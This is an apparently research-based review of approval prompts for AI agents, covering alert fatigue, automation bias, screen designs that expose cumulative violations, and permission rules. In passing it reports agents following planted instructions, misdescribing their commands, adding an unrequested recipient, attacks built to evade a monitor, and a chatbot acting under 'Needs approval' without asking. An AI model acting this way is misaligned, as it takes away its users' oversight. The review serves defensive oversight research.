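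The students saw fewer than five screens a day on average, and more than a third were risky. A developer may answer dozens of prompts in one session, nearly all harmless. Asking less often will help, but these students became less alert even with a few prompts a day. Some of the decline may have happened because rejecting an app meant finding another one, and because the students could see that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule. The analysis also covers only risky apps, so it does not show whether the changing screens helped people tell risky apps from safe ones or just made them more likely to refuse any app.

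Vance and colleagues introduced four new designs every four days to keep the screens novel, but the rejection rate still fell by 11 percentage points. How the method would work over a year of daily use is unknown.

### Forcing attention to the decisive fact

Varying the whole prompt draws people's attention, but not necessarily to the part that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to direct attention to a single field, the publisher's name. They hired people online to review games, one of which appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in. An imitation Windows dialog then offered to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for half of the participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for the rest. Some versions of the dialog highlighted the name, and others disabled the install button until the user had waited, swiped the mouse across the name or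 typed it out.

Because the experiment included both genuine and suspicious publishers, its published counts give a false refusal rate as well as a catch rate, and so a d′:

| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 0.1 |
| Name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Animated highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 0.7 |
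| Typing out the name | 32% | 60% | 0.7 |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the suspicious plug-in almost as often as the genuine one. The other designs cut suspicious installations by about half or nearly half and barely changed the number of genuine ones. This is a good result because it shows that people got better at telling the two apart rather than just refusing more often.

Each participant had seen the dialog only once, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran another experiment on repetition. They asked people to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. One field counted the dialogs dismissed so far. Halfway through, it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared, and around 60% never did. The yellow and black highlight had worked very well when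 people saw it once, but here only 15% of people obeyed with it. With the designs that forced people to wait, swipe or type, between 43% and 73% obeyed, and typing worked best.

People with the plain dialogs had dismissed many more of them by then, because they could work faster. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues stopped the plain versions after 22 repetitions, about the number that people with the slower designs had seen, the rates were still only 13% without the highlight and 19% with it. The highlight lost most of its effect, which is a reason for caution about any display that relies on color alone, including diffs. The task was artificial, though, and people tired of swiping and typing had more reason to try the "No" button. *Harder to Ignore?*, a later study by the same team, varied how often the dialog appeared. According to Vance and colleagues, more frequent exposure cut the share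 who noticed the change at once to a third.

### Medication alerts: too many, or too many repeats?

Prescribing software alerts clinicians to drug interactions and allergies, and many systems also display reminders about vaccines or tests. Studies cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of medication alerts. Some overrides have led to serious harm, including deaths, but many are justified.

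Ancker and colleagues studied what causes the overrides, using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centers in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting any given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, so three more would cut it to about a third of its original level. Separately, acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Busy clinicians were no more likely to override reminders than others, by either measure of workload, patients or visits.

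Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Many of the first group may just have been sticking to a considered decision, which is a simpler explanation than habituation. A clinician who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test learns nothing from a second reminder about it.

To test for habituation more directly, Ancker and colleagues looked at six newly introduced reminders. If novelty wears off, acceptance should start high and then drop. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, which may be because many patients have already had the shot by late in the season. This is weak evidence against habituation in general, because six reminders is a small sample and the clinicians had seen similar ones for years, so the new ones may never have seemed novel. Ancker and colleagues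 also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, which may have lowered acceptance too. In a 2026 interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically reported dismissing such alerts quickly because they had opened the record for another reason. A coding agent's prompt has an advantage because it concerns the developer's current task, unless the developer has moved on to something else while the agent runs.

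Removing useless alerts, the obvious remedy, can lower the override rate without making people more attentive. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. If they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is also 86%, while paying no more attention than before. The pharmacists still saved time, but only a test with alerts of known importance could show whether they also became more vigilant.

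### Following wrong advice

Clinicians who dismiss correct alerts trust the machine too little, but people can also trust it too much, which is called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

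A randomized trial from 2025 suggests that training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases, with optional diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, and those with unaltered advice scored 85%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the gap on those was about 23 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect a lack of good advice rather than automation bias, because a doctor who spotted an error and ignored it still went without the help the comparison group had. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

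These failures need different remedies. When people overlook valid warnings, designers can make those warnings more noticeable or remove useless ones around them. Greater prominence could do harm when the advice is wrong and people already trust it, so they need a way to check it instead. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's.

An approval prompt can produce both failures. It interrupts like a warning, so people learn to dismiss it, but the agent's description of the command works like advice. If that description is wrong, making it bigger and brighter would mislead more people. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues avoided this problem by highlighting the publisher's name, which a certificate authority has to sign, instead of the program's name, which a malicious program can choose for itself. For an agent's action, the equivalent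 would be facts that the software can establish without relying on the agent, such as the exact recipient of a file or the number of rows that a command would delete.

### What friction costs

Delays, swiping and typing all take time, even on harmless requests, which are most of what a reviewer sees. Typing was the slowest design that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried. Swiping took a median of 37 seconds at first, mostly because people had to learn the gesture, and still added three or four seconds once they had learned it.

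Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and swiping adds 3.5 seconds to each request. Reviewers would then spend about an hour swiping for every dangerous request. If swiping raised the catch rate from 14% to 58%, as it raised the detection rate in the experiment with repeated dialogs, each additional catch would take a little over two hours. That is well worth it to protect a live database but far too long for edits that anyone can undo.

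Friction can also stop useful work. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran another version of the game experiment in which the dialog requested either harmless permission to store a website cookie or dangerous access to every file on the computer. With the ordinary dialog, 57% of people granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. With an animated highlight and a ten-second delay, the figures dropped to 24% and 19%, but people distinguished the two requests no better (d′ stayed at about 0.2). They had become more willing to refuse everything, or had lost patience. Making people type out the permission cut approvals of the dangerous request to 7% and raised d′ to about 0.7, but only 23% granted the harmless one. Each typing group had only about 30 people, so these figures are rough.

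Some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason for overriding a severe alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists this among remedies that have proved feasible at single sites, which is weak evidence in their favor. The requirement creates a record that others can check and might make clinicians think about the override, but they might also learn to enter a meaningless reason, such as "ok", to get past the alert quickly.

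People can avoid friction altogether if it becomes too tiresome. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. Staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. Claude Code's users can turn off approval prompts with a single setting, so a design that doubled the catch rate would gain nothing if it led half of them to do so.

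## Four text approval screens compared

Delays and extra clicks can make a reviewer look at a prompt for longer, but they can't add facts the prompt leaves out. Hossain and colleagues tested the effects of showing more facts in a prompt and of arranging the same facts differently. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's proposed actions, half of them harmful, and made 960 decisions.

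### A forbidden result from permitted steps

Their main example is the invoice case described earlier. The request to send the file looks acceptable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows, even though the user had said the auditor may receive only summary totals.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the request itself. Highlighting the recipient would help a reviewer catch the payment but not the invoices. Two-thirds of the harmful requests in the experiment were cumulative. The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

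### The screens and their design

Each volunteer used only one of the four screens, so 20 people tried each. The first three (the short prompt, the exact details, and the full log with the user's instruction) add facts step by step. The fourth, here called the consequence screen, rearranges the log's facts according to four design principles:

- Quote the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
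- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
- Link every claim to the recorded steps behind it, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

For the invoices, the screen shows "summary totals only" at the top. Directly above the buttons, it shows the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then a statement that the file would go to the auditor. It highlights the two steps that support this, and the reviewer can open them. Hossain and colleagues left out any statement that the transfer breaks the user's rule because the log contained no such verdict, and adding one would have given the fourth group more information than the third.

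*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) gives a theoretical reason to expect arrangement to matter. It calls two displays informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in one from the other, and computationally equivalent if those inferences are also as quick and easy to make. Inferences from a list are often slower and harder because the reader has to search for the relevant facts, which may be far apart. In the invoice log, for example, the line about raw rows is several steps away from the request to send the file. The paper's analysis uses models of how people solve physics and geometry problems, so it explains why arrangement could help reviewers but doesn't show that it does.

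There is some evidence from hospital staff. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment in which 16 intensive-care nurses decided which of two patients needed attention first. They were faster and more accurate with displays that combined each patient's readings than with a commercial monitor and separate infusion pumps. Nine of the 16 still preferred the conventional displays, so designers should measure errors rather than ask reviewers which screen they like. The new displays also turned numbers into graphics, so arrangement was not the only difference.

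### More facts or better arrangement?

| Screen | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

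Most of the improvement came from additional facts. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when Hossain and colleagues rearranged the log's contents. After they adjusted for task type and length, decision order, and differences between people and scenarios, the effect of arrangement alone was −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Arrangement might therefore have prevented more than half of the harmful approvals that remained with the full log, or it might have slightly increased them.

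The intervals for comprehension and for approvals of harmless requests also include zero. Only the interval for decision time excludes zero. People with the consequence screen decided about 5.4 seconds faster than those with the log, with an interval of 0.1 to 11 seconds.

The effect of adding facts is larger, but the log screen introduced the user's restriction and the history of events together, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. The restriction alone may explain much of the effect, since a reviewer who sees "summary totals only" has a reason to ask what is in the file. In a separate test, the automated monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply the fourth screen's statements detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 30 when it could not compare the action with the user's restriction. People may not rely on the restriction in the same way. A fifth screen with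 the exact details and the restriction but no history would have shown how much the restriction contributed by itself, and it would probably take much less time to read than a log.

The Brier scores improved at every step, which Hossain and colleagues describe as better calibration. Nearly all of the improvement reflects people being right more often, and there is little sign that the richer screens made them better judges of their own accuracy. A reviewer who always stated a confidence equal to the group's accuracy would have scored 0.216 with the short prompt, where 68.3% of decisions were correct, and 0.155 with the consequence screen, where 80.8% were. That fall of 0.061 is close to the actual fall of 0.067.

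The log and the consequence screen also demanded more of people, scoring about 16 points higher than the short prompt on a standard workload questionnaire. At the median speeds, someone who answered 60 requests a day would spend 16 minutes with the short prompt and 33 with the consequence screen. Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents they tried relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. A screen that takes half a minute to read fits poorly into such a product unless it appears only for the few actions that need it.

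### Better judgment or more refusals?

People with the richer screens refused more harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity or thresholds, but their counts are sufficient for a rough estimate. With the short prompt, people refused 54 of 120 harmful requests and 10 of 120 harmless ones. Since z(0.45) = −0.126 and z(0.083) = −1.383, d′ is 1.26 and c is 0.75. The same calculation for the other screens gives:

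| Screen | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers told harmful from harmless requests better as the screens improved, and they also needed less suspicion before refusing. Two rearranged formulas show how much each change matters. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, then

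catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false refusal rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

If the consequence screen had only made reviewers more suspicious, lowering c from 0.75 to 0.19 while d′ stayed at 1.26, the catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 67% and the false refusal rate from 8% to about 21%. If it had only improved their judgment, raising d′ to 1.77 while c stayed at 0.75, the catch rate would have been about 55% and the false refusal rate about 5%. Much of the gain in caught actions could therefore have come from greater suspicion alone. The benefit of better judgment shows mainly in the false refusal rate, which rose to 14% rather than about 21%.

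The evidence for the change in threshold is also firmer than the evidence for the rise in d′. If all 960 decisions were independent, the fall of 0.57 in c between the first and last screens would have a margin of error of about 0.27. The rise of 0.52 in d′ would have a margin of about 0.54, which is just wide enough to include zero. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made 12 of the decisions.

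In other experiments, displays have moved people's thresholds without improving their judgment. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI help, but d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Knowing more about the task improved people's d′ but did not affect their thresholds. The puzzles did not involve approving actions, so thresholds may not shift in the same direction on an approval screen.

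Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern when AI models reviewed another AI's restaurant recommendations. The models always had the customer reviews they needed to spot a bad recommendation. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how the AI had supposedly checked it, false refusals rose from 39% to 60%, while d′ did not fall. Three of the five models accounted for most of the increase. A longer account contains more claims to doubt. A log might affect human reviewers in the same way, but the study did not include any.

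Each model judged every recommendation both with and without labels showing which restaurant each customer review concerned. Adding the labels cut the odds of a false refusal by about two-thirds. The labels supplied a missing fact, so the comparison doesn't test arrangement alone, but it supports tying each piece of evidence to the thing it describes.

The d′ and c figures for the four screens are also approximate because they pool the answers of 20 people. Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008), in *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*, give an example from memory research in which d′ is 2.0 for every item but the threshold is two units lower for half of them. Combining all the items gives a d′ of 1.43, however much data the researcher collects. Pooling people with different thresholds has a similar effect, so the volunteers were probably somewhat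 better at telling requests apart than the table suggests. Comparisons between screens are uncertain too, because a screen that made people's thresholds more alike would raise the pooled d′ without improving anyone's judgment.

*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains a better method, a multilevel regression that estimates each person's d′ and c and the group averages. The regression requires each person's answers, because totals do not show how people differed.

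### Where the best screen failed

People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests on the consequence screen, even though the decisive fact was directly above the buttons. The consequence screen had fewer harmful approvals than the log for both cumulative violations (22 of 80 against 29 of 80) and local ones (7 of 40 against 10 of 40). In the 12-step tasks, where a log is most tedious to read, people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the consequence screen and 20 of 60 with the log.

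People approved violations that depended on a chain of several steps in 7 of 30 decisions with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. That is plausible, but people using the log did better on these cases than on cumulative violations in general, and they should have done worse if long chains were especially hard to follow. With so few decisions, the lack of improvement could easily be due to chance.

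The wording of the statement may also have caused some of the 17 false refusals. An honest file of totals is also built from raw invoice rows, because the agent has to read the rows to add them up. The monitor treats a new file as descended from everything the agent read to make it. This keeps sensitive origins in the record, but the rule alone cannot distinguish a total from a copy. A reviewer also needs to know what the file contains, so "the file contains 300 invoice rows" would have been a clearer warning.

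The volunteers always saw correct statements, which a real product could not guarantee. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative ones, but only 60 when the attacks were designed to evade it and 51 when parts of the record were missing. A confidently worded summary that omits a violation could be worse than no summary, especially since some ways of presenting an agent's work raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

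Their links to the evidence can guard against this only if reviewers use them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Some saw only a general notice at the start, while others got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. In a web search task, where checking was easy, 10% of people with the notice and 50% of those with the alert noticed anything odd. In an email task that needed more careful checking, the figures were 9% and 15%. The groups for each task were small, but the pattern suggests that a link to the evidence will help little if following it takes much effort.

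If a monitor can work out an action's consequence and compare it with the user's restriction, a person may not need to review the action. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor as an automatic block. In 120 runs with planted instructions, one agent carried out a harmful action 52 times without the block and 6 times with it. With the block, it still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The researchers propose that the monitor handle the clear cases and send people the ones where the record is incomplete. This is a sensible division of work, but their volunteers did not review any such cases, so nobody knows how well people would judge them.

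### The volunteers and the share of harmful requests

Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media. The volunteers were not professional reviewers and had none of their own data at risk. The researchers do not report whether they assigned people to the screens at random. If they did not, some of the differences between screens could come from who used which one. They also did not preregister the study (commit publicly to an analysis before seeing the results), and they call their findings exploratory. The steady improvement across the four screens is encouraging, but it would take a larger study to show whether arrangement helps.

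The even mix of harmful and harmless requests affects the conclusions more than any of this. The rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets the best threshold at zero when harmful and harmless requests are equally common and equally important. All four groups had thresholds above zero, so any screen that made people more willing to refuse was likely to improve their results.

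Suppose instead that 1% of requests are harmful and that reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. With the consequence screen, they would stop about three more harmful actions per 1,000 requests than with the short prompt, but block about 58 more harmless ones. The share of correct decisions would fall from 91% to 86%. The consequence screen leads to more correct decisions than the short prompt only if at least 16% of requests are harmful.

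Each additional catch would come with about 19 false refusals. That is acceptable if the harm is serious enough, so the ratio alone does not make the short prompt better. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request might also become less suspicious, which would reduce both the extra catches and the extra refusals.

### Showing the action that will run

An approval screen can't help if its description doesn't match what the agent is about to do. This can happen when the agent writes the description, because it may misunderstand its own command or, if it has followed planted instructions, give a misleading account of it. The description is then least reliable when the reviewer most needs it to be right. A mismatch can also arise if the action changes after the reviewer approves it.

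*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies an idea from European rules for remote payments to AI agents. Under those rules, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the approval code. The paper proposes that software the agent cannot alter should record the proposed action in full, create the prompt from that record, and then run only the recorded action. The prompt can include the agent's explanation if it clearly labels the explanation as the agent's own.

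Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 AI models as approvers. In one case, an agent asked to email a report to the user's boss added a recipient the user had not requested and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, and all 15 refused when shown a prompt created from the recorded action. Across a larger set of attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the prompt created from the recorded action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The results show that even an attentive approver has little chance of catching an extra recipient when the prompt omits the name, but no people took part, so they do not show how often a tired reviewer would notice a name that is included.

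Reviewers sometimes need to see a command's effects as well as its exact text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approval prompts had played a part in 31 of 290 user reports, because the prompts showed commands rather than their effects on files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` can be accurate and look routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. To judge that request, the reviewer needs to know which files the script would change, so the software has to work this out before showing the prompt.

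## Asking less often: confirmation points and standing rules

The richer screens that Hossain and colleagues tested are practical only if the agent rarely asks. Asking less often might also improve people's decisions by slowing habituation. A filter could let through actions that look safe, users could set rules in advance, or the agent could ask only at certain points in a task. One experiment tested filters and advance rules by counting how many unwanted actions people blocked. Another tested asking only at certain points by measuring how long tasks took.

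### Three ways to supervise the same day

Ting Yan ran the first experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in August 2026. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, were excess actions, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

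One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, Yan had an AI model sort the actions beforehand. The model let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven excess actions. The third group first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant then followed those rules.

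| | Approve everything | Filter | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. After adjustment, the rules group blocked a smaller share of excess actions than the group that approved everything, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules and filter groups differed by 14.5 points, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

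The filter group is the cleaner test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions, because its members, like the first group, ruled on every excess action. Seven of their 10 prompts concerned excess actions, compared with seven of 18 in the first group. They also spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, perhaps because the filter had removed the easiest ones. They still blocked slightly fewer excess actions than the first group, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

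This does not rule out a benefit in longer use. Eighteen prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and the decline in Anthropic's trial was most visible after 50 or more. The filter saved people time without a clear loss of protection, but it referred every excess action to them, and a filter that missed some would have done worse.

### How "ask me first" became yes

The rules group did poorly mostly because participants approved excess actions when prompted. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 245 excess actions the assistant attempted in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules allowed 15. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

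If they had refused those 199 at the same rate as the group that was asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of all excess actions, slightly more than that group did. So the rules themselves did little harm, but they also saved each participant only about two prompts. The rules group was spared seven prompts, but five of those were for required actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, that fell outside all four categories and ran without a prompt whatever the participant chose.

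Approval varied a good deal with the kind of action:

| Excess action | Approve everything | Filter | Rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
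| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which costs nothing and might help. Some of the other approvals may also have been sincere, since a traveler can reasonably decide to buy insurance they hadn't requested. Excess actions are therefore not always harmful, and these figures are not quite catch rates. Without the phone call, the share blocked rises to 68% in the first group and 60% in the filter group. Less reassuringly, people in the first group approved a permanent deletion exactly as often as a $12 purchase.

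The percentages in the last column come from a selected set of people. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information did not get a prompt about private messages, so the people who were asked were probably more willing to say yes. Yan therefore does not treat the difference in approval rates as an effect of the rules. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if every participant whose rule settled an excess action would have refused it when asked, the rules group's approval rate would be 133 out of 245, or 54%, which is still well above the first group's 40%.

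Recruitment also complicates the comparison. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for only the rules group because it was small. The later recruits did not create the gap, because the rules group in the randomly assigned sample already blocked 25 points less than the group that approved everything. But that sample had only 16 people in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, a split that chance would rarely produce if each group was equally likely. Some people may have given up when they reached the page of rules, and those who carried on may have been more accommodating.

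People who set rules may have been more willing to approve because they felt that the rules already protected them, but the study did not collect their reasons. Participants' stated preferences were a weak guide to their later decisions. Before the simulated day began, they said what the assistant should do in eight examples. When they were later prompted about excess actions that matched an example they had answered with "never", they approved 24 of 56. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

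### Rules that settle something

For private information, "never" would have been the perfect rule, because every action involving it was excess. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask me first". They could not know what would come up that day, and a rule covering all private information is a big commitment.

Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 people decided whether an assistant could share particular pieces of data for particular requests. They chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time, so they settled 45% of cases permanently, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's study. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in more than the breadth of their rules. People chose "always" 56% of the time for entertainment but only 22% of the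 time for finance. Standing rules can also make mistakes permanent. When people wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time, and in nearly two-fifths of those cases they told the assistant to always share it.

Many developers say they have firm limits. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% said the same of administrator rights. Tools could block such actions outright instead of prompting for approval. Another choice is how often to ask: 22% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 21% approved requests by default. These two groups are probably mostly different people, and fewer prompts would not suit both equally. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

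One well-chosen rule may be enough for some jobs. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes a user who let the agent OpenClaw handle outreach on one condition, "nothing sends without a human," and took part only in the decision to send. Other users complained that the agent asked again about steps they had already authorized, or that the approval box never appeared on a machine without a screen. One of them thought the repeated requests meant they had set the agent up wrongly. These are individual accounts, and they don't show how carefully the first user read the outgoing messages, but they suggest that users tolerate a prompt better when it concerns a decision they want to keep for themselves.

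A rule also needs software that can recognize the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that assigns tools to categories based on their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. That would not satisfy a security engineer, and the test included no deliberately misleading descriptions. Still, the simulated rules blocked 86% of what they should have, which makes them far more reliable than the people in the rules group, who refused a third of the excess actions that came back to them.

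Users of commercial products can't always tell what a rule does. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but Michael and Roesner found that it created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. When questioned, it claimed to have inferred permission from the request. The user could stop this behavior only by blocking the tool. An email draft is harmless, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked.

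Yan suggests showing people, before they choose a rule, which actions would still need their approval. For actions that can be undone, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. The software could also use past answers to propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. *Hedwig* (2026), a prototype coding agent, adjusts how often it asks based on the developer's approvals, rejections and edits, but it has not yet been tested with users. Wu, Yang and colleagues predicted people's data-sharing choices with 85% accuracy, partly from their earlier choices. But a system that learned from the approvals of Yan's rules group would infer that they wanted the assistant to read their private messages.

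Fewer prompts would also give people less reason to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved actions that users had set the software to approve automatically. Fewer prompts could therefore prevent harm even if people judged each one no better than before. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that asking about every action let more danger through than asking about only some, but this result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed.

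### When to ask during a long task

By contrast, many agents that operate a browser or a desktop carry out a whole task and let the user check only the result. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats how often such an agent should stop for a check as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to finish correctly in the least time.

They began by watching eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and editing an image. When something went wrong, most people went through the same four stages:

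- **Confirm:** look at the result and decide whether it is right.
- **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
- **Correct:** tell the agent what to do differently.
- **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

A check after every step wastes time on steps that went well. With a single check at the end, one early error can spoil everything after it. The model of Zhou and colleagues finds the best compromise. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of activity takes a fixed time, the expected time still to be spent on checks and repairs is:

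T(i, j) = t_confirm + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, and Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end if the later checks are in the best places, and it is zero after the last step. The first term is the time for the check itself. The second covers the case where every step is right, and the sum covers each possible first error, from step i + 1 to step j. An error at step m means inspecting m − i steps, giving a correction, repeating everything from m to j, and carrying on from the last good step. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each point.

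In a hypothetical example, a task has two steps of 60 seconds each. The agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and confirming a result or inspecting a step takes five seconds. The example omits the time to type corrections, because someone has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

With one step left, V(1) = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + V(1)), which gives 22.5 seconds. V(1) appears on both sides because the agent may fail again on the second attempt. The expected total is 45 seconds if the user checks after each step and 56 seconds if the user checks only at the end, mainly because an error in the first step then means repeating 120 seconds of work instead of 60. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, checking only at the end is faster, at about nine seconds compared with about 13 for two checks. The two schedules take the same expected time when the agent gets each step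 right about 93% of the time.

In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and only a final check when it was right 99% of the time. If one stretch of the task was especially error-prone, the checks clustered there.

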